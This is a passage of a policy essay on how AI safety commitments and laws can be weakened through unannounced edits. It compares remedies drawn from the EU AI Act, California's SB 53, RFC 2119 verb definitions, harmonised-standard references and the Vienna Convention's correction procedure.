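A change log is easier to read, but its author can leave changes out. OpenAI narrowed a testing requirement in its framework in 2025 and did not include that in its list of changes. The code of practice is stricter on this point than the American laws. Its signatories must also give the AI Office the full text of each version, so officials can check the log against it.

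A clause defining the verbs would settle what a change from one to another meant, though it would not prevent the change. SB 53's framework duty is in a California code that defines "shall" as mandatory and "may" as permissive, so nobody can claim that "shall" was only a strong suggestion. The AI Act defines many terms but not its verbs, so lawyers rely on the drafting guides and the courts. Companies' safety frameworks would gain the most from such a clause, since they are full of "will", "would" and "aim to". A company could quickly adopt the one from RFC 2119.

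Fixed-date references deal with the fifth kind of change. The Commission's published reference to a harmonised standard, for example, names a particular edition. If the standards body later weakens the text, companies that follow the new edition get no presumption of compliance until the Commission publishes a new reference. Improvements are delayed in the same way. Fixed dates may be unsuitable for company frameworks, because a law that froze every framework on one date would also freeze the weak ones.

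Legal review helps if it comes before the decision and the reviewers have enough time. The lawyer-linguists had about five weeks with the AI Act, and errors such as the missing "nicht" still got through in some of the 24 languages. The legal reviewers in Paris had much less time, and by the French account one of them put in the wrong word. The Senate's clerk both made and fixed the mistake in the Deficit Reduction Act. People who check a text can also change it, so someone else should see a list of their changes.

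The 2026 White House accord appears to have none of the five.

Much of this would matter less if every change had to be public before it took effect. Under Article 79 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty's depositary has to announce even a small correction and wait for objections. SB 53, by contrast, lets a developer publish a material change up to 30 days after making it. If California required notice first, outsiders still couldn't veto a weaker promise, but they could object before the company released a model under it.
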